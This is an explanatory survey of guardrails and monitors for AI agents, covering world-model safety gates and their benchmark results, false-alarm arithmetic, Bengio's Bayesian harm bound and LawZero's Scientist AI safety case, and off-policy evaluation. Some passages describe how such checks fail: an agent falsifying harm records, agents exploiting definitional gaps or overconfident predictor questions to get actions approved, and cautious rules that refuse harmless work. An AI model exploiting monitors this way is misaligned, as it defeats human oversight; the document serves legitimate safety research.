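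The most common problem was that agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others misread the simulated result, or used the simulator to confirm a first guess when they should have compared alternatives. Qian and colleagues also found that runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though harder tasks may cause both more calls and more failures. In their published algorithm, each simulation also uses one of the agent's limited turns, leaving fewer for real moves, so some of the lower success rate may come from that limit and not from bad judgment.

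### Safety scores without foresight

An enforced gate applies whether or not the agent heeds it, but its safety score can mislead in a different way. Zhao and colleagues tested this by corrupting the forecasts in HarnessAudit. In the most drastic version, full inversion, they reversed every forecast, so the gate blocked actions the world model predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were risky. In the log example, such a gate would block the agent from compressing the logs and allow it to delete them.

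With inverted forecasts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.1 for safety adherence, compared with 85.1 with real forecasts, but only 13.7 for task completion. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for adherence and 4.7 for completion. Most actions are harmless, so the inverted gate blocked most of what the agents tried, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A high adherence score is therefore evidence of foresight only if task completion has not fallen sharply.

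By that standard, the real gate did more than just block Qwen's actions, since adherence rose by 8.3 points and completion fell by only 1.2. For GLM-5.3-Flash, adherence rose by 10.1 points but completion fell by 8.4, so blocking may account for much more of the gain. A gate that blocked the same share of actions at random would be a better comparison than the inverted gate, but the paper does not include one.

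The milder corruptions kept the forecaster's verdict of risky or safe and corrupted only the explanation. When Qwen received irrelevant text instead of the reasons for a block, adherence rose by a further 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. GLM showed a similar pattern, while both scores fell for Gemini. Because the gate still had the real verdict, the evidence supports only the conclusion that, for two of the three agents, the explanation helped them find another way to finish the task and was not needed to keep them within the rules. Zhao and colleagues conclude more broadly, from the fact that safety gains persisted, that agents do not faithfully use what the forecasts say.

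The SafePred experiments support the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's risk advice, the agent still complied with the policies in all 44 long-term-risk tasks but completed just seven (15.9%). When they removed only the long-term prediction, compliance fell to about 93%, the same as with no guardrail. This is direct evidence that the prediction contributed to compliance, although the difference was three tasks.

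### Running the action in a copy

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with a trial run of the action. Before each checked action, they recreated the current state in a sandbox, a separate copy in which nothing affects the live environment. They ran the action there and gave the observed result to the gate and the agent. This removes the forecaster's errors about the action's immediate effects.

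| Agent | Gate with forecasts | Gate with sandbox results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Gemini's adherence was ten points higher with real results than with forecasts, and its completion was slightly higher. Real results made hardly any difference to the other two agents' adherence, and all three agents still broke rules.

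Violations remained because the sandbox tests a single action against the safety checks available at that moment. According to the paper, later decisions do not always preserve what the test established. For example, an agent may pass a check on a redacted draft and then send the original. Since the gate tests later actions too, some violations probably also came from actions exempt from checking or from rules that the sandbox checks did not cover, but the paper does not break down the violations by cause.

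The limit is more basic for delayed harm. Nobody will audit a copy of the billing server, so the overseer would still need a forecast of what happens in three months.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A guardrail that checks every action makes many decisions, nearly all of them about harmless actions. Suppose that 2% of actions are harmful, that the guardrail catches 80% of these, and that it raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 actions, 20 are harmful and the guardrail catches 16. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 16 of its 65 alarms are right, or about 25%. In general, if π is the share of harmful actions, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

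πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The chance of at least one error grows with the length of the task. If false alarms are independent, a harmless 50-action task has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of finishing without one. In every 1,000 actions, the guardrail misses 4 harmful ones, so about 18% of 50-action tasks would contain at least one missed harmful action.

These rates are not pessimistic. Chen and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 4.5% for SafePred on recorded WASP steps. At that rate, 10% of harmless 50-action tasks would finish without a false alarm. The best guardrail in that comparison had a rate of 2.5%, at which 28% would. For 95% of such tasks to finish without a false alarm, the rate would have to be about 0.1% per action. At that rate, with the same recall, 94% of alarms would be correct.

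False alarms probably cluster, because a guardrail that misinterprets a task will flag many of its steps. More tasks would then finish without a false alarm than the formula predicts, since it assumes that alarms are independent, and the rest would have several alarms each. Lin and colleagues don't need that assumption, because they set DreamGuard's thresholds on whole runs.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on the response to it. A guardrail that halts the agent would end 92% of the harmless 50-action tasks in the example. If the guardrail requires a revision instead, the agent has to make a new plan and use more tokens, which is bearable if it can find another route. If a person has to review each alarm, three out of four reviews will be of harmless actions, and the reviewer may start approving actions without looking at them.

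### Why the developers' results look better

Part of the disagreement comes from what was counted. SafePred's false-alarm rate of 4.5% is per action, but Lin and colleagues counted whole runs when they tested it on SafetyDrift, and it raised an alarm in 44.4% of the safe ones. A rate of 4.5% per action would produce about the same result in runs of 13 actions. SafePred's low detection rate in that test is harder to explain. It flagged only 37.0% of the unsafe runs, so an alarm was slightly more common in safe runs than in unsafe ones. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, it flagged 14.7% of unsafe runs and 30.8% of safe ones. On the other two benchmarks, its alarms were informative, with false-alarm rates of 5.1% and 1.2%.

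The tasks also differ. SafePred's largest gain in compliance was on WASP, which tests prompt injections. Chen and colleagues class all of WASP's risks as short-term, and forecasts are most accurate one step ahead. SafePred's agent also received its forecasts from a different, newer model, whereas in the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the model made its own forecasts and could often identify the danger without them. For example, one agent with no world model switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because it had identified the risk of a shock.

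Zhao and colleagues tested a general version of the design with forecasters that were mostly general-purpose models following a prompt. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the lack of specialized training matters, since training on recorded runs raised next-state accuracy in SciWorld from 73% at best to nearly 99%. VANGUARD and DreamGuard were both trained to judge risk, and nobody in these studies has given either of them inverted forecasts. DreamGuard's developers ran it live beside a GPT-5.1 agent, where it achieved a safety rate of 72.9%, well below its detection rate on recorded SafetyDrift runs.

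## Estimating the probability of harm across rival theories of the world

A guardrail with one world model produces one forecast, even when the evidence fits several theories of how the world works. For example, a company's records may fit both the theory that auditors never open old logs and the theory that they will ask for them this year. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that keeps many theories and weights each by the evidence. It blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under a theory that is still plausible.

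The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, because the right member's estimate of the risk cannot be higher than the highest one. But some members are more credible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for choosing which members' estimates to consider.

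### An average and a cautious reading

A theory τ assigns a probability to everything the system might observe. Each theory starts with a prior weight P(τ). After the system has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives the theory a posterior weight

P(τ | D) = P(τ) P_τ(D) / Σ P(τ′) P_τ′(D),

where P_τ(D) is the probability that τ assigned to the data, and the sum runs over all the theories. Harm is a yes-or-no event H. For a context x, which includes the situation and the proposed action, each theory supplies a probability of harm, P(H = 1 | x, τ, D). The overseer wants the probability under the true theory, τ*, but doesn't know which theory that is.

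Suppose two theories remain about the request to delete old logs. Under theory A, auditors rarely use old logs, and the deletion has a 0.1% chance of ruining the audit. Under theory B, they trace old transactions, and the chance is 60%. The evidence gives A a weight of 0.95 and B a weight of 0.05. The weighted average is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03095, or about 3.1%.

A guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would allow the deletion if it used this average, but the cautious rule uses 60% and blocks it. The average reasonably summarizes what the overseer knows, but it is not the risk under either theory.

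### Why the bounds hold

The simpler bound applies to independent data, meaning that every observation comes separately from the same unchanging distribution. The guardrail looks for the theory τ̃ with the largest product of weight and harm probability. For A the product is 0.00095 and for B it is 0.03, so τ̃ is B. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D).

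The true theory generated the data, so its weight eventually exceeds that of every rival. From then on, a rival can have a larger product of weight and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher than the true theory's. If no rival has a larger product, τ̃ is the true theory or ties with it, and the bound still holds.

The proof requires a countable set of distinct theories, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The set must include the true theory, with a prior weight above zero. The proof does not establish how many observations are enough. If B were true but a run of misleading evidence had reduced its weight to 0.1%, the rule would select A and return an estimate of 0.1%.

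An agent's records are rarely independent, because its earlier actions determine what it sees. It may never do anything that distinguishes A from B, in which case the true theory never comes to dominate. For such data, the proof shows that for any δ between 0 and 1, the true theory's weight stays at or above δP(τ*) with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the system runs.

On average, 1 divided by the true theory's weight does not rise. Bengio and colleagues liken this quantity to the price of a stock that no investor can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying the stock and selling it if it reached that value. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior.

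The guardrail then ranks the theories by weight and keeps a plausible set. A theory belongs to the set if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α < δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) in the plausible set.

This holds because the true theory stays in the set with that probability, and when it does, the highest value in the set is at least as high as the true theory's value.

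The choice of α can decide the outcome. B holds 5% of the weight, so it is in the plausible set if α is 0.05 or less. With α = 0.1, only A remains and the estimated probability of harm drops from 60% to 0.1%. If each theory had a prior of 0.5 and the overseer wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which would keep B in the set.

A weaker version of the bound doesn't require a plausible set. It divides the largest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability by δP(τ*). Here that gives 0.03 / 0.025 = 1.2, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

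### What caution costs

Suppose 1,000 companies face this choice and the weights are right, so that A is true for 950 of them and B for 50. If all of them delete their logs, about one audit fails in the A group and 30 fail in the B group. An AI following the cautious rule refuses all 1,000 requests, including about 969 that would have done no harm. It refuses roughly 31 harmless deletions for every failed audit it prevents.

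With the earlier figures of $50,000 for a failed audit and $500 for the disk space, refusing is still worthwhile. But an overseer who compared expected costs using the average probability would refuse too, since 3.1% of $50,000 is about $1,550, which is more than $500.

The two approaches give different answers as evidence against B accumulates. Suppose each company receives a letter from its auditors that is ten times as likely under A as under B. B's weight falls to about 0.5% and the average risk to about 0.4%. The expected damage is then about $200, so the overseer who compares expected costs allows the deletion. The rule for independent data still gives 60%, because B's product (about 0.003) is larger than A's (about 0.001). Across 1,000 companies in this position, an overseer following that rule would give up $500,000 worth of disk space to avoid about $200,000 in damage. The rule would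 switch to A only when B's weight fell below about 0.17%.

The cautious reading is easier to justify when the weights on the theories are unreliable or when no benefit could compensate for the harm. For routine decisions where the size of the possible harm is known, it prevents a lot of useful work.

### A simulation with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features are valuable. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. A lever's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each pull adds random noise. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, but it ends early if a single reward exceeds a limit and the machine explodes. This rule imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety.

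The team compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that used the average and with one that "cheated" by knowing the true theory. Over 10,000 episodes, they found the following:

- With a low risk threshold, the average rule had no explosions. With a higher one it had many, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The rule for dependent data was extremely conservative when α was near 0. It rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.
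- With α in between, it performed much like the average rule, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- The rule for independent data, whose assumptions this game violates, was about as conservative as the other cautious rule with a low α.

Many explosions occurred even under the cheating guardrail when it allowed risks of up to 10% per pull. At the 10% limit, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%, so a threshold for single actions has to depend on how many actions the agent will take.

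The results do not show a clear advantage for caution over averaging. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. The middling values of α that let the agent earn rewards were presumably far higher, and so not covered by the guarantee. In a further test, large values of α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%.

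### Scientist AI

The simulation could calculate every weight exactly because it had only 1,024 theories. For the real world, Bengio proposes getting estimates from Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put it forward in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the design, a formal safety case, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

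The design starts by rewriting the training data. If an engineer writes "nobody needs the old logs", the dataset records that this engineer claimed this on this date. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate how likely it is to be true from all the evidence it would help to explain. Only direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter the data as facts. This is meant to let an overseer ask whether the auditors will need the logs and get an estimate of the answer instead of an imitation of what an engineer would write.

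The predictor learns to approximate the posterior probability of such statements, given a fixed dataset. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that may bear on a question, and the predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, a property the safety case calls consequence invariance. People can still ask the predictor about consequences, including the effects of releasing a forecast, but they may not select a predictor for making forecasts that led to results somebody preferred.

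As a guardrail, the predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event H with and without the proposed action. A separate program blocks the action if the log-odds of H rise by more than a set amount. (The odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm.) If keeping the logs carries a 0.1% risk of H and deleting them carries a 3.1% risk, deletion multiplies the odds by about 32. A rise from one in a million to 32 in a million also multiplies the odds by about 32, so a strict threshold could block many actions whose absolute risk is tiny.

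This rule uses the predictor's averaged probability. Its designers allow for error by setting a conservative threshold, but they do not search for the most pessimistic plausible theory, so the Bayesian harm bound doesn't directly apply to the rule.

### LawZero's safety case

The safety case addresses whether training might accidentally produce a predictor that misleads the overseer. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, by more than an agreed amount compared with never answering. H might be the event that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect it or shut it down. The central theorem is that at every step of training,

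probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof sorts randomly initialised predictors into groups by their training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

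The theorem follows in a few lines from these definitions, so the main question is whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and few of the possible errors fit this pattern. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors. They acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

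The paper's illustration is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each user. If 1% of predictors make any one of these errors and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so small almost entirely because the example does. One learned flaw, such as a failure to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause most of the 10,000 errors at once, so the share might be much closer to 1%.

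The safety case reports no experiments. It proposes searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. The experimental study described on LawZero's *Research* page examines whether existing language models detect disturbances to their internal activations, so it doesn't test Scientist AI.

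LawZero claims in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in this design. It also states that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The exclusion of honest mistakes matters a great deal for an overseer, because an honest guardrail can still lack evidence about audits.

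### Whether the true theory is on the list

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the Bayesian harm bound, argues that the bound guarantees nothing if the list of theories omits the true one. Suppose the auditors have new software that rejects any account with a gap in its logs, which makes the true risk 95%. If the guardrail considers only A and B, its most cautious estimate is 60%. The critique adds that checking whether the list contains an adequate theory means checking whether the system understands the world well enough, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve.

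Bengio and colleagues partly address the case where the data are independent and none of the theories is true. The weight can then concentrate on the theories that come closest to predicting the data, but those theories may still be wrong about harm. The weight also may not settle on one theory. If a coin is fair and the only theories are that it lands heads 70% or 30% of the time, the weight swings between them forever.

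The safety case relies on a very broad set of theories, expressed in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length, with shorter descriptions receiving more prior weight. This breadth makes it plausible that the set includes the true theory, and the set is countable, as required. But a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a prior weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹, and the bound for dependent data would need α to be even smaller.

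More data would eliminate theories that predict badly, but not a theory that matches the truth on everything observed so far and differs only in predicting disaster from an action nobody has tried. A list long enough to include the truth is likely to include many such theories, and the cautious rule would reject harmless actions because of them. Bengio and colleagues describe this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

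### Specifying harm and approximating the weights

Both approaches need a definition of H. A failed audit is easy to judge, but "the company suffers serious damage" is open to interpretation. Bengio treats the possible meanings of a written rule as further uncertainty, so a theory can include a reading of the rule as well as an account of the world. In the safety case, the designers choose H. According to the safety case, their definition need not be perfect, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor is never trained to prevent H. But an agent trained to get its actions past the guardrail would tend to exploit any gap in the definition.

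A related problem is that the data include only recorded harm. A theory in which H means "harm occurred" and a theory in which H means "the records show harm" make identical predictions as long as the recording works. If an agent falsifies the records, the new data favour the second theory, which is wrong. The harm-bound paper offers a partial remedy, which is to set α small enough that both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the first falsification. The guardrail can then block that attempt if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

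Approximation is a further source of error. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that neural networks can come closer to the true posterior as computing power grows, so more powerful systems could have tighter safety bounds. The usual worry is the opposite, that risk grows with capability. But small errors in the weights can change the result greatly. For example, if a network estimated B's weight at 0.1% instead of 5%, the rule for independent data would give 0.1% instead of 60%. The plausible set is also much harder to approximate than the weights.

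The safety case assumes that, with enough training, the predictor's estimates come close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will be asked in use. It may still be badly overconfident on rare questions, and an agent searching for actions that would be approved could find those questions. Bengio asks how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit such loopholes, and leaves the question open.

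### A predictor inside a larger system

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also points out that other software can use a predictor to pursue goals. A program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to free disk space, then take that action. The combined system would have an objective even though the predictor has none, and a theorem about training can't prevent anyone from building it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues more broadly that the approach would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI.

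The safety case concedes the point about software and proposes putting any goals in separate code that people can audit, with the predictor checking each action. This is a reasonable answer for a guardrail, because an overseer mainly needs a forecaster with no stake in whether the agent gets its way, but it doesn't establish that the whole system is safe. Many actions that each pass the check could together cause serious harm, and the paper separately assumes that they won't. It also accepts that the predictor might have beliefs in its internal activations that it cannot express in words.

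Ordinary commercial practice could also undermine the design. If a company deployed several versions of a predictor and kept the one that produced the best results, it would be selecting for consequences, which the training rules forbid.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The harm bound belongs to a broader programme called "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. The programme aims to build AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, as engineers do for some safety-critical machines. Bengio and colleagues describe three components: a world model, a specification of which states are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy would violate the specification. In their version, the weighted theories are the world model, H is the specification, and the verifier compares the cautious estimate of the probability of harm with a threshold before each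 action.

The programme allows guarantees that are only probabilistic, or that hold only as data or computation grows without limit. Bengio and colleagues regard whether and how the programme can be carried out as an open question. LawZero's 2026 safety case adds a detailed design for the predictor, but not a working verifier for open-ended tasks. Such a verifier would still need a usable definition of harm, a measured limit on the predictor's errors, and a proof that covers the agent as well as the predictor. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI.

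## Estimating an untried policy's results from records of past actions

A company that has handled many requests to free disk space has records of what its staff or earlier agents did and what happened afterwards. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different policy would have performed, without running it. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, not a written safety policy like those SafePred checks. The logging policy produced the records, and the target policy is the one the overseer wants to judge.

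Each record contains a situation x, an action a and an outcome y. In the log example, y is 1 if the audit later failed and 0 if it did not. Let b(a | x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a | x) the same probability for the target policy. We want to estimate V(π), what the average outcome would have been if the target policy had handled the requests. Since y marks a harm, a lower V(π) is better.

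### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to records of actions that the target policy would take more often than the logging policy did. The target policy's average outcome is

V(π) = Σ P(x) π(a | x) E[y | x, a],

where the sum runs over all situations and actions. Multiplying and dividing by b(a | x) leaves the value unchanged:

V(π) = Σ P(x) b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] × E[y | x, a].

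This is now an average over situations and actions as the logging policy produces them, which is what the log contains. With n records, the estimate is

V_IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased if the logging probabilities are correct, the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, and no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Unbiased means that the estimate's average over many repetitions of the logging would equal the true value. The method does not require a model of how audits work.

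Suppose the company has 1,000 records. In each case the engineers chose at random, deleting the old logs with 1% probability and compressing them otherwise. They deleted logs 10 times, and one audit failed as a result. The overseer wants to judge an agent that would always delete. Each deletion gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and each compression a weight of 0, so the estimated risk of a failed audit is 100 × 1 / 1,000 = 10%.

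Only ten records contribute to this figure. The exact 95% confidence interval for one failure in ten trials runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so an overseer with a 5% threshold cannot tell whether to allow the deletions. If that one audit had succeeded, the estimate would have been zero, but even with a true risk of 4%, ten deletions in a row would be harmless about two times in three. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%, the overseer would need 59 deletions without a failure, or about 5,900 records at this rate of deletion. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 300,000 records.

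### Using a model of outcomes

The direct method fits a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, then averages the predictions over the actions the target policy would take. It doesn't need the logging probabilities, and it can use data from similar cases, such as deletions on other kinds of server. It is unbiased only if the model's errors average to zero over the target policy's actions. A model fitted mainly to deletions on test servers could give a precise but badly wrong estimate for billing servers.

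The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct estimate and uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ [ Σ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ],

where the inner sum runs over the possible actions. If the logging probabilities are correct, the second term equals the model's average error with its sign reversed, so the error cancels. If the model is correct, the differences yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ) average zero whatever the weights are. The estimator is therefore unbiased if either part is correct, provided that the model was fitted to separate records and no hidden factor is at work.

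For example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests concern servers under audit, and the model predicts a 40% risk from deleting logs on those servers and no risk elsewhere. The direct estimate for the agent that always deletes is 4%. By chance, two of the ten logged deletions were on servers under audit, twice the expected number, and one of them led to the failure. The correction is 0.1 × [(1 − 0.4) + (0 − 0.4)] = 0.02, so the doubly robust estimate is 6%. Importance sampling alone gave 10%, partly because servers under audit were over-represented among the deletions.

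Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied this technique to single decisions and found that it improved on existing methods in all their comparisons. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended it to sequences of decisions. The protection is most useful when the logging probabilities are estimates. In the tests of *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), replacing exact probabilities with estimated ones harmed importance sampling more than any other problem the study introduced did, but hardly affected the doubly robust estimates.

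### Bounds that hold with a chosen confidence

An overseer deciding whether to deploy a policy needs a limit on how bad it could be, as well as a best estimate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) defines high-confidence off-policy evaluation as finding a lower bound on a policy's value that is correct with a preset level of confidence. Thomas and colleagues developed such bounds for importance sampling in 2015. One version, which *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses to decide when a new policy is safe to deploy, relies on an inequality by Maurer and Pontil. When y marks harm, the matching limit is an upper one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

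V(π) ≤ V_IS + √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s² is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes wᵢyᵢ and c is the largest value a weighted outcome could have.

For the ten deletions, s² is about 10 and c is 100. At 95% confidence the bound is 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.86 = 1.23, which rules out nothing. Most of the bound comes from the last term, which allows for a rare record with a weight of 100 that is missing from the log. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the bound falls to 0.136.

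*Bootstrapping with Models* proposes tighter, approximate bounds. Its method repeatedly resamples the records, fits a model of the environment to each sample and measures how much the resulting estimates vary. This needs less data, but an error that every fitted model shares will not show up as variation.

### Why long tasks defeat reweighting

For a task with many steps, a run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the target policy is 1.2 times as likely as the logging policy to take each recorded action, a 50-step run has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Weights average 1 across all possible runs, so most other runs must have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few runs with huge weights.

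The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². It equals n if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single record dominates. In the log example it is 10. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 50 steps. If the target policy chooses the first action 60% of the time, the effective sample size is about 14% of the number of runs in a large log. If it chooses that action 90% of the time, the share falls to about one in 55 billion.

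One partial remedy is per-decision importance sampling, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes for service agents. It weights each reward by only the ratios up to that step, which helps with rewards that arrive early but not with an audit at the end. Another is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes but adds some bias. Analysts can also cap large ratios, which adds bias too.

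These remedies may leave little evidence. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used 500 patients' records to evaluate language models that recommend treatment. For the base model, a preset cap affected 89% of the step-by-step ratios, and the effective sample size was 2.1. One patient's record had 63% of the total weight.

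### Actions that the records do not contain

If the engineers had a rule to always compress billing logs, the records would contain no deletions, and the weight for a deletion would have a zero in its denominator. Overlap is the requirement that b(a | x) be above zero wherever π(a | x) is. Without it, only a model can produce an estimate, and there are no records of the action to correct the model. This seriously limits an overseer, because it most needs to judge new strategies, and careful staff will have deliberately avoided the most dangerous actions.

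Overlap can also be too weak to be useful even where it exists. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a limit on the precision of any estimator that reweights outcomes. Take any group of situations and actions, and let α be the probability that the target policy produces a member of the group, β the same probability for the logging policy, and σ the smallest standard deviation of outcomes within the group. Then

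standard error ≥ σα / √(βn).

Their full formula has a further factor that can only raise the limit. For deletions, α is 1, β is 0.01 and, if the risk is 10%, σ is 0.3. No adjustment to the weights can then bring the standard error below 0.3 / √10, or about 9.5 percentage points, which is the standard error of an ordinary trial of ten deletions.

What matters is how likely the logging policy was to take the target policy's actions. A logging policy that rarely varies can still provide good overlap if it prefers the same actions as the target, according to *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*

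In online advertising, the logging probabilities are often missing. *Beyond IPS* (2026) therefore recommends the direct method where the records cover a new policy well, and live tests where they do not. A failed advertising test usually does little harm, but an overseer testing an AI would have to find a setting where the same is true, such as a server whose logs are backed up.

### Hidden reasons for past choices

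If the engineers had not deleted at random but had picked servers that auditors never examine, and nobody had recorded why, every estimator described so far would understate the risk to other servers. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. (A market price conditional on a decision can mislead for the same reason.)

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) states that no method can recover a policy's value if hidden factors can have unlimited influence. An analyst who assumes a limit on that influence can calculate a range of possible values. For example, suppose a hidden factor could have doubled or halved the odds that the engineers deleted a set of logs. The correct weight for each deletion could then be anywhere from about 50 to 200. If the analyst divides by the total weight, the 10% estimate becomes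 a range from 2.7% to 30%, before accounting for chance.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the narrowest such range that the data support for processes with no fixed end. But small uncertainties in the weights multiply over many steps, so 10% per step becomes a factor of 117 over 50 steps. This helps explain why the paper on sequential decisions finds such estimates almost always unreliable, even when it limits the hidden factors.

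Language models remove part of this problem. A model's output depends only on its input and on random sampling, so a log that stores the full input records everything else that influenced the output. But people still choose which model to use, and their reasons can also affect how they rate it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly.

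Jin and Syrgkanis prove that two other sources can supply the missing information. Replaying stored inputs through each model shows what it would have written, and a small experiment that assigns models at random provides unbiased ratings of such outputs. The usage log is then needed only to reduce random error. In a test on news summaries, they measured regret, the average loss in quality from recommending a model other than the best one. With 20 randomised ratings and a log of 2,000, the best two methods that used the log had a regret of 0.013, compared with 0.017 for the experiment alone. Two others did worse than the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better than the best of these four methods.

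The proof covers only single responses. An overseer can replay an agent's first decision from a stored input, but the second decision depends on how the server responds to the first.

### When the action is a piece of text

The probability of a language model's response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even a single response behaves like a long task. Landesberg and Narayan measured the effect using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt. The target policies were an identical copy, the same model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and a deliberately unhelpful version.

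| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged responses typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The copy should have scored 100%, since its probabilities are the same as the logging policy's. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that differences in how software splits text into tokens, or inconsistent results from the model provider's interface, corrupted the reported probabilities. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size, but importance sampling with the smoothed weights put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This may be because the log contained few responses of the kind the new policies tend to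 write, as the last column of the table shows.

The direct method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The team generated new responses from each policy and scored them with a cheap model, after calibrating its scores against those of GPT-5, which they used as a substitute for human judgment. Adding the doubly robust correction did not help. Similarly, Jin and Syrgkanis found that the correction nearly doubled the error, from 0.084 to 0.161, when they fitted their model to randomised data alone.

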